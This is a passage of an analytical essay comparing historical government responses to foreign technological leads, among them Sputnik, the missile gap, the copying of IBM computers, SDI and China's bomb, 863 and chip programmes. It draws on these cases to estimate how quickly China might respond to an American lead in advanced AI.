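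President Eisenhower believed all this but was unmoved. He wanted a scientific satellite that would not delay the military's missiles or reveal their technology. He also wanted to establish that any country's satellite could pass freely over another's territory, which would later protect American spy satellites. In 1955 his administration therefore chose the navy's Vanguard, two stages of which were still under development, over an army proposal that used the existing Redstone rocket and could have flown a year sooner. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's assistants, had warned the executive secretary of the National Security Council in May that this was "a race that we cannot afford to lose", but Eisenhower did not think it was a race.

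Eisenhower's judgement about Sputnik looks better now than it did in 1957. The satellite crossed the United States many times without permission, which set the precedent he wanted for satellites to fly over other countries. But he misjudged how other people would react. He told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and neither the press nor the public believed him.

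Eisenhower had already heard most of what Sputnik revealed about Soviet rockets. Voters, journalists and members of Congress had not, and they could hurt him politically if he stayed calm. In December 1957 the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite exploded on live television. The army launched America's first satellite on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik, using a Redstone-derived rocket it had offered in 1955. Congress created the space agency NASA and voted money for science education later that year. In 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first man in space, President Kennedy committed the country to landing on the Moon, which it did in 1969.

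The first American launch came quickly because the army already had a rocket nearly ready. Stalin's decision, made within two weeks, likewise relied on a small laboratory that had been studying the problem for over two years. A government can appear inactive while preparing to move quickly after a shock.

China's leaders face no elections, so public alarm would affect them less directly. But their advisers could easily judge as Eisenhower did, accepting every fact about an American AI model while denying that it matters who gets there first, so more intelligence about the model would not change their minds.

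### Leads that did not exist

Sputnik alarmed Americans more than it should have. If the Soviets could put a satellite into orbit, they could presumably send a nuclear warhead to Chicago, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. In 1958, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. They relied mainly on what Soviet factories could produce, because they had little evidence of what the factories were actually producing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

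Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of a large Soviet force. He couldn't publish them without admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace, and the planes had photographed only part of the country. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed far more territory, a new estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was even lower, and the United States was ahead.

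The United States had begun expanding its missile programmes partly because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead, though rivalry between the armed services and concern about keeping jobs also drove the build-up. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961, American officials announced that the United States was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength. The following year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, in part to make up for the long-range ones he lacked, and brought both countries close to nuclear war.

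The Manhattan Project began largely as a response to a German lead that proved illusory. Germany had a head start in 1939 and some of the world's best physicists, and scientists in Britain and America reasonably feared that it would get the bomb first. The Allies also tried to slow the German project. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant in Norway that supplied it with heavy water, a material used in reactors. At Farm Hall, the German chemist Paul Harteck said that if the Germans had worked on a larger scale, the British secret service would have killed the scientists.

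These mistakes should worry anyone who hopes that Beijing will keep underestimating American AI. Fear of a rival's lead can produce a crash programme or sabotage even if the lead isn't real. American companies that exaggerate their progress to investors give Chinese analysts the same kind of misleading evidence that Khrushchev's boasts gave the CIA.

### Copying IBM

Soviet leaders did not seriously doubt that American computers were better. Soviet engineers had built capable machines since the early 1950s, but in small numbers and to many different designs, so a program written for one machine usually would not run on another. In April 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. It was a commercial product, with published manuals and customers in many countries.

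In December 1967 the Soviet leadership ordered the development of a unified family of computers, and by the end of 1969 it had decided to copy IBM's. Some of the country's best designers objected that this would make them permanent followers. But the supporters of copying had a strong argument. IBM's customers had spent years writing programs, and the Soviet Union could run all of them without paying if its machines worked the same way.

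The first copies of IBM's System/360 appeared in 1972, eight years after the original. The Soviet Union and its allies went on to make thousands of them, which gave factories and ministries much better computers than before. But IBM had already announced the next generation, System/370, in 1970. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives. Western export controls made it harder to buy the equipment. Soviet spies stole a good deal of it, but the stolen machines came without the suppliers and technicians who kept them running.

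The Soviet atomic bomb had also taken eight years from first signal to success. A country that can destroy its rival's cities gets only limited benefit from a better bomb design, so the bomb the Soviet Union had in 1949 met its needs, whereas the computer it had in 1972 was already out of date.

By the early 1980s, Soviet generals understood what the American lead in electronics would mean in war. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, argued publicly that electronically guided precision weapons would soon rival the effect of small nuclear ones. In 1983 he told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. His government could do little to close the gap, and removed him from his post in 1984.

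### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". The Soviet government learned of it immediately, from television, but had difficulty judging whether the technology would ever work.

Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov soon concluded that their country could defeat such a shield for much less than it would cost to build. They suggested decoys, extra warheads and missiles whose engines burned out before a laser could hit them. Suppose a shield stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. An attacker who launches 1,000 gets 100 through, and one who launches 2,000 gets 200 through unless the defender doubles the shield as well. The attacker has the advantage whenever an extra warhead or decoy is cheaper than the means of stopping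 it.

In July 1985 the Soviet leadership went beyond the cheap option and approved a large package of research on space weapons and missile defences, much of which the defence industry had wanted anyway. One result, a test model of a laser battle station, failed to reach orbit in May 1987 and fell into the Pacific.

Mikhail Gorbachev also tried to bargain. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he offered Reagan deep cuts in nuclear weapons if SDI research stayed in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Early in 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two men signed one that December. Historians still argue about how much SDI frightened him. His scientists had advised him that the missile shield could be beaten cheaply, which probably made the condition easier to drop, and he wanted to spend less on arms in any case. The United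 States never built the shield that Reagan had described.

Governments with little hope of matching a lead may therefore try to make it matter less. China could respond to American AI by hardening its networks and hiding its nuclear weapons better, without building a rival superintelligence. Decoys worked in theory because Soviet engineers knew roughly what a laser could do, but nobody can design a cheap countermeasure with the same confidence against an AI that might invent new kinds of attack.

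### How long the responses took

| Case | First signal | Belief at the top | Decision | Capability | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Autumn 1941 | Partial in 1942, full in August 1945 | August 1945 | August 1949 | Nearly 4 years to a crash programme, then 4 to a bomb |
| Germany and the American bomb | 1940 | Never during the war | None | None | 5 years before the physicists believed it |
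| Germany and Allied codebreaking | June 1941 at the latest | Never during the war | None, apart from routine precautions | None | Not recognised before defeat |
| United States and Sputnik | September 1954 | By 1955, but judged unimportant | Slow programme in 1955, urgent one in late 1957 | January 1958 | 3 years to urgency, then 4 months to orbit |
| Missile gap | October 1957 | Widespread, though Eisenhower doubted it | Expansion from 1958 | Early 1960s | Nearly 4 years to correct the mistake |
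| Soviet copies of IBM computers | April 1964 | By 1967 | December 1967 | 1972 | Nearly 4 years to decide, then over 4 to the first copies |
| Soviet Union and SDI | March 1983 | 1983, with doubts | July 1985 | No working equivalent | Over 2 years to decide |

In the real contests where a government eventually made a serious effort, the effort began two to four years after the first signal of a rival's lead. Doubt, competing priorities or indifference caused most of the delay. Once Hiroshima and Sputnik had made the lead impossible to ignore, governments made their decisions within weeks. A similar delay would leave China much further behind if American AI were speeding up its own development.

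These lags are only a rough guide because they depend on the choice of first signal, and hindsight makes that choice too easy. Flyorov's reasoning stands out because he was right, but the archives also contain warnings about weapons that never worked. Measuring the Soviet lag from Kurchatov's first reading of the British report in late 1942 would shorten it by a year.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because dramatic responses make cases famous. As a made-up example, suppose governments have faced 50 foreign leads and responded dramatically to five. If historians wrote about those five and only five of the other 45, a reader would think that half of all leads provoke a dramatic response, when only a tenth do. Many countries have been behind in machine tools, jet engines or medicines for decades and simply bought what they needed, and nobody describes them as having failed to recognise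 the lead.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. Germany's failure to realise that Enigma had been broken is well known only because the British eventually disclosed it. Governments may have missed other leads that were never disclosed, so nobody can say how often a lead goes unrecognised. The cases also come mostly from the world wars and the Cold War, when leaders already saw the other side as a mortal enemy or a likely one. They are therefore better evidence of how a response can fail than of how likely a government is to respond.

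### When the lead is in commercial software

Stalin couldn't buy an American atomic bomb and test it, but Chinese engineers can use many American AI models on the day they are released. Even the restricted Mythos had a comparable public successor within months. An afternoon of using such a model would dispel the kind of suspicion Beria had, that the bomb was a trick. Disbelief about AI must therefore be about what comes next, as Eisenhower's indifference was, and no demonstration of the current model can settle that.

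Frequent releases may also prevent a single shock like Hiroshima. Each new model is somewhat better than the last, so people get used to the progress, and officials can wait for the next model before deciding anything. An accident or a large cyberattack could still cause such a shock, but might draw more attention to the danger of AI in general than to the size of the American lead.

China's private companies speed up its response in one respect. They copy American models without waiting for orders, so the country gains capability before its leaders have decided that they need it. In the Soviet Union, nobody could build a reactor or a computer industry until the leadership ordered it.

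A stolen AI model would also go out of date faster than a stolen bomb design. The design that Fuchs handed over in 1945 was still worth copying in 1949, because one working bomb was enough to end the monopoly. A model stolen today would be well behind the best within a year or so. The IBM case is therefore the closest of these precedents, since Soviet engineers could read the manuals and run IBM's programs but still finished each copy after IBM had moved on. But Soviet factories took four years to produce the first copies, while Chinese companies have usually matched American models in well under a year. Chinese companies write software about as well as anyone, and their most serious shortage, like that of the Soviet engineers, is in the hardware it runs on.

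## How China has responded to foreign technological leads before

China has been behind the leading powers in most technologies for nearly two centuries, so its history may be a better guide to how Beijing reacts to a foreign lead than the Soviet or American cases. Its governments have taken anywhere from less than two years to decades to respond.

### Guns and steamships

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, got its first clear evidence of a foreign technological lead in the Opium War of 1839–42, when British steamships and guns easily defeated its forces. The scholar Wei Yuan soon urged China to learn the foreigners' techniques in order to control them. The court did little until 1860, when British and French troops entered Beijing and burned the emperor's summer palace while a huge rebellion was already threatening the dynasty.

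Officials then built arsenals and shipyards, sent 120 boys to study in the United States and bought two German battleships larger than anything in the Japanese navy. But conservatives had the students recalled early, the civil service examinations still tested the Confucian classics, and regional officials ran separate fleets. In 1894–95 Japan, which had started modernising at about the same time, destroyed China's northern fleet while most of the southern ships stayed away.

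The Qing court recognised that foreign powers had better weapons but overlooked the schools, industry and public finance that let them keep improving those weapons. Chinese leaders could make a similar mistake about AI by preparing for an American model that is good at hacking while overlooking the automated research that will produce its successors. They do know the history, however, and Bequelin (2026) argues in *Shooting the Suns* that the part science played in rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse still shapes how its state and society approach AI.

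### The atomic bomb

Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in August 1946, partly to keep American threats from frightening his followers. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that the head of the Party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists soon afterwards, especially experts in rocketry and nuclear energy. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet nuclear test and hinted that Soviet bombs would protect China. The film strengthened Mao's resolve to have his own bomb.

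American threats made getting nuclear weapons urgent for China. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered using them in the Korean War, and the United States threatened China with them again in the Taiwan Strait crisis that began in September 1954. In October 1954, Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on China's economy instead, but offered a small research reactor because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin.

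On 15 January 1955, Mao and other leaders heard reports from the geologist Li Siguang and the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Prospectors had just found promising uranium deposits, and Qian used a Geiger counter to show how to detect the ore, according to EBSCO's *China Explodes Its First Nuclear Bomb*. The leaders approved a secret weapons programme at the meeting. According to the Nuclear Museum, Mao said China needed the bomb to keep other countries from intimidating it.

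Sixteen days later Premier Zhou Enlai spoke to the State Council about atomic energy. He admitted in the speech, *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting* (Zhou, 1955), that the leaders could only recognise the terms in the documents when Li and Qian first briefed them. He asked Yang Xiufeng, the minister in charge of higher education, whether he understood atomic energy. Yang said no, and Zhou told him to attend lectures. Zhou wanted 300 to 500 specialists and ordered the transfer of physicists who were stuck in university administration. He also announced a nationwide petition against making or using atomic weapons.

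In the English translation, Zhou says that China will be able to master "atomic weapons", but the Chinese term is 原子能, "atomic energy", and the original speech is about peaceful uses. A foreign analyst reading the translation would have guessed right about the weapons programme because of this error. As with Stalin, the leaders' public position was a poor guide to what they had decided.

Soviet nuclear help to China grew and shrank with Khrushchev's need for Mao's support. In their 1988 history *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai thought the Soviet Union had pledged full-scale assistance in order to get Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this, because newer documents show that Moscow offered in 1956 to give up its share in the mines. In their account, Khrushchev agreed to help with weapons in 1957 as a reward for Mao's support against rivals in Moscow. He lost confidence in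 Mao when China shelled a Taiwanese-held island in 1958 without consulting him.

In June 1959 Khrushchev cancelled the delivery of a model atomic bomb to China, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left. China renamed its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the cancellation, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. It tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, nearly ten years after deciding to build one and despite a famine that had killed tens of millions of people.

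Losing Soviet help slowed China's nuclear programme but may also have made the Chinese more determined, which suggests that export controls may not make Beijing give up on AI. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1960 Soviet engineers had already helped to set up a whole nuclear industry, and China needed only one design that worked. China also made no attempt for decades to match the American arsenal, because a small force that could survive an attack and hit back was enough to deter one.

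### Three telegraph workers and four scientists

Chinese leaders have sometimes learned of a foreign lead from people far below them. In March 1974, three young telegraph workers wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai about communications satellites, which work best in one orbit that other countries were filling up. Kulacki and Lewis (2009), in *A Place for One's Mat*, report that Zhou passed the letter to four Politburo members in May. The leadership approved a satellite in spring 1975. Deng Xiaoping later grew impatient and tried to buy one from the United States, but the talks failed, and China launched its own in April 1984.

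Deng was much less interested in sending people into space. Qian Xuesen, who had led China's missile programme, sought support in 1977 and 1978 for a crash effort to do so by 1985. In August 1978 Deng cancelled what remained of the existing project, concluding that China "should not participate in the space race". He knew the Americans and Soviets were ahead, but thought practical satellites were more urgent.

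In March 1983, President Reagan announced a planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which reopened the question of how China should respond to foreign technological leads. Some Chinese scientists argued that SDI's real objective was to advance new technology and the American economy. Some officials wanted China to start its own high-technology programme in response, while others wanted to wait until the country was richer. They argued for almost three years without any change in policy.

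On 3 March 1986 four veteran weapons scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, bypassed the bureaucracy and sent a proposal directly to Deng Xiaoping. Deng's son-in-law, Zhang Hong, who had once shared an office with Wang Daheng, delivered it. Their cover letter mentioned the US Strategic Defense Initiative, and *863计划* (Liu 2019) adds that Europe's Eureka research programme and a Japanese technology plan also worried them. They wrote that nobody could buy truly advanced technology, and that if China started late it might never recover. Deng replied on 5 March that the matter was very important and that the government must decide without delay.

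*The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz, 2019) uses leaked documents to show that Premier Zhao Ziyang had been preparing such a policy since 1983. The quick reply that made the letter famous therefore gives a misleading idea of how the decision came about. One of Zhao's main inspirations was *The Third Wave*, a bestseller by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, which predicted that information technology would transform society as farming and industry had. In October 1983 Zhao told officials that China might be able to skip some stages of industrial development, and set up two groups to study how. The four scientists used the same vocabulary in their letter.

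Deng's note put Zhao in charge. Zhao fell from power in 1989 for opposing martial law, and many later accounts quote an edited version of the note without his name. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* credits the approval to Deng's "strategic vision and resolution" and does not mention Zhao. Readers who rely on such accounts would expect Chinese leaders to respond to foreign technology when a single letter persuades a single leader, and would miss the three years of preparation.

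Toffler's influence also shows that a speculative American idea can reach China's top leaders. Party conservatives attacked the book in February 1984 because it seemed to replace the Marxist theory of history, and the authorities briefly banned it. Within months it was openly on sale, and publishers printed as many as a million copies. Wang Huning, who now sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, cited Toffler repeatedly in the 1990s. Marxist objections to the idea of superintelligence might therefore delay its acceptance but not prevent it. But Toffler offered a poor country a shortcut to growth, which is easier for its leaders to believe in than a prediction that they will lose everything.

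### What the 863 Programme achieved

After months of work by more than a hundred experts, the leadership approved the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter, in October 1986. Its budget of 10 billion yuan, about half of China's annual defence spending, astonished the scientists. When officials had asked Wang Ganchang what he needed, he had suggested 10 million yuan according to Kulacki and Lewis, or 200 million a year according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). But planners expected the work to take about 15 years. Spread evenly over that time, the money came to about a third of one per cent of the 1986 state budget each year.

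Deng told the planners to put civilian uses first. Nearly a third of the funding went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. Defence was only one of seven fields, and China did not build a missile shield. A narrower response would have prepared China for a weapon, but the United States never built it.

It is hard to say how much the programme achieved. Xinmin Weekly, a state-owned magazine, credits it with output worth more than a trillion yuan but doesn't explain the figure. The clearest result is in space, where a committee under the programme revived the plan for human spaceflight in 1987. Opponents held the plan up for five years, the Politburo Standing Committee approved it in September 1992, and the first Chinese astronaut flew in October 2003. The programme as a whole narrowed gaps and trained people over three decades, ending in 2016, but it was not a quick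 way to overtake a rival.

### The Gulf War and the Belgrade bombing

In early 1991 an American-led coalition used stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons to defeat an Iraqi army that had much Soviet and Chinese equipment. China's Central Military Commission ordered a study of the war within days of its end. By June Jiang Zemin, the Party's general secretary, was saying that China lagged far behind in weapons and that some gaps were growing.

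China adopted a new military strategy only in January 1993, 22 months after the study began. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) attributes the delay to the split in the leadership after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Generals were busy proving their loyalty, and the Party could not agree on economic policy. Deng's reformers won the argument in 1992, a Party congress confirmed their victory in October, and the military then finished its new strategy in about three months.

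Fravel argues more broadly that China makes a major change in strategy when warfare has shifted and the Party is united. His theory also fits an earlier case. Soviet forces threatened China from 1969, but political turmoil delayed a new strategy until 1980. In 1993, by contrast, Chinese leaders considered their surroundings safer than at any time since 1949. They changed strategy because they had seen what modern weapons could do to an army like their own.

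The new strategy called for preparing to win "local wars" under high-technology conditions. General Zhang Wannian proposed "fists" (mobile naval, air and missile units) and "assassin's maces" (advanced weapons for subduing a stronger enemy). After the United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in 1996, China began looking for ways to keep them at a distance. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"* traces China's "carrier killer" missiles, which cost far less than the ships they threaten, partly to that crisis.

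On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American B-2 stealth bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States called it a mistake, which few people in China believed. According to South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a 'wake-up' call*, the accuracy of the bombs impressed the Chinese military, which then gave priority to air defence, including radar that could detect stealth aircraft. A quarter of a century later, China was still developing its first intercontinental bomber.

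Even this shock did not change the leaders' priorities. Some officials wanted to move defence up the list of national goals, but at their summer retreat in August 1999 the leaders kept economic growth first. They gave military research more money without putting the country on a war footing. An American AI incident that frightened China's leaders could easily have the same result.

### Computer chips

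China recognised the importance of semiconductors early but still fell behind. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, traces China's plans for the industry back to the 1950s and judges that the earlier ones failed. Mao's Cultural Revolution was a major reason, because it closed universities for years from 1966 while American and Japanese companies were learning to mass-produce chips.

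Money and political support were not enough for China to catch up in chipmaking. The government approved Project 908 in 1990, but its factory in Wuxi took about seven years to start production, and by then its technology was several generations old. Officials had spent much of that time arranging funds and importing the production line. From the mid-1990s China relied more on foreign partners, capital and experienced engineers, and the Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) lists Huahong and SMIC among the leading firms that emerged. Ho's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2025) describes a dramatic change in the world's chip industry since China made self-sufficiency a national priority in 2015, but Chinese factories still cannot make the most advanced chips.

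Like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers, Chinese chipmakers were trying to catch up with a technology that kept improving. They also had to make millions of nearly flawless chips at a price buyers would pay, whereas China's atomic bomb programme supplied only the state, which was not concerned about price. Frontier AI has also kept improving, but the first superintelligence might resemble the bomb if having one at all mattered more than having the best.

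### From signal to capability

| Foreign lead | First signal | Belief at the top | Decision | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships and modern guns | 1839–42 | After 1860, limited mostly to weapons | 1861 onwards | Modern fleet by the late 1880s, lost in 1895 |
| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | By 1950 | January 1955 | October 1964 |
| Communications satellites | 1960s; letter to Zhou in March 1974 | May 1974 | March 1975 | April 1984 |
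| Human spaceflight | 1961 | By 1966, but judged less urgent | 1970, cancelled in 1978, revived in 1992 | October 2003 |
| SDI and the wider technology race | March 1983 | October 1983 | October 1986 | Gradual, until 2016 |
| Precision warfare | Early 1991 | By June 1991 | January 1993 | Gradual, from the late 1990s |
| Advanced chips | 1950s | 1950s | Repeated plans since then | Still behind in 2026 |

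Since 1949, Chinese leaders have usually decided to respond to a foreign technological lead within one to five years of taking it seriously, and have then needed about a decade to build what they wanted. Human spaceflight is the main exception to the speed of the decision because, unlike nuclear threats and precision bombs, an American in orbit did not endanger the Party or its army. The table leaves out the many foreign technologies that China bought, so it makes a deliberate national response look more common than it is.

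### Would Xi respond in the same way?

Xi Jinping faces fewer rivals than Deng did. In 1986 Deng had Hu Yaobang and the conservative elder Chen Yun review the 863 plan before the Politburo discussed it, and in 1991 and 1992 divisions in the Party delayed a military strategy that the generals already wanted. If Xi became convinced that American AI threatened his rule, he could probably act within weeks. According to Fravel's theory, unity behind one leader should also make military change easier, although Xi has purged many of the senior officers who would have to propose and carry it out.

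Xi's concentration of power also makes it more important who can persuade him. The scientists of 1986 could reach Deng through his son-in-law, and Zhao was receptive to the same ideas. In 1991 a space official passed a proposal for human spaceflight through the same son-in-law to another of Deng's relatives. Experts can reach Xi through formal routes, such as Politburo study sessions and his meetings with company founders, but a specialist who lectures the whole Politburo on a subject Xi has chosen is poorly placed to tell him that his policy is wrong. Little is known about any private routes to him.

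The senior AI experts also differ from the four scientists, who had built China's nuclear and space programmes for the state and drew authority from that success. The scientists stood to gain from a new programme, but they weren't selling anything. A founder who tells Xi that superintelligence is coming is also asking for chips and contracts, and Xi might discount the warning for that reason. The experts without a product to sell include Song-Chun Zhu, who doubts that today's language models are the way to general intelligence.

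China's private AI companies, which don't wait for orders from the state, have a small precedent in Stone, the country's first private computer company, which engineers founded in 1984. Bequelin recounts that Stone quickly beat earlier state projects at software for typing Chinese characters, and that ministries were among its first customers. The state could also take control of AI researchers, though it can't create advanced chips by decree. Zhou moved physicists by decree in 1955, and current travel limits on AI specialists show that the government still claims a say over where they go.

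Fravel leaves nuclear strategy out of his theory because the Party never delegated it to the generals. Its leaders worked it out with civilian scientists and weapons designers. If Beijing treated superintelligence the same way, the first sign might be a physicist or computer scientist suddenly disappearing from teaching, or a new office under the Central Science and Technology Commission. Such a decision would be unlikely to appear first in military journals, so outsiders who focus on the military might miss it.

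The greatest difference from the earlier cases is that China would have less time to respond. It could safely spend 22 months on a new military strategy because the United States was not planning to attack it and American weapons improved slowly. If American AI sped up its own development fourfold, the same delay would widen the gap by five and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. A ten-year programme like the one that built China's atomic bomb would be far too slow unless China's own AI did most of the work.

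Beijing would then probably look for countermeasures, as it did against aircraft carriers and stealth bombers. But its military had years to study those weapons first, and might have only months to study a superintelligence.
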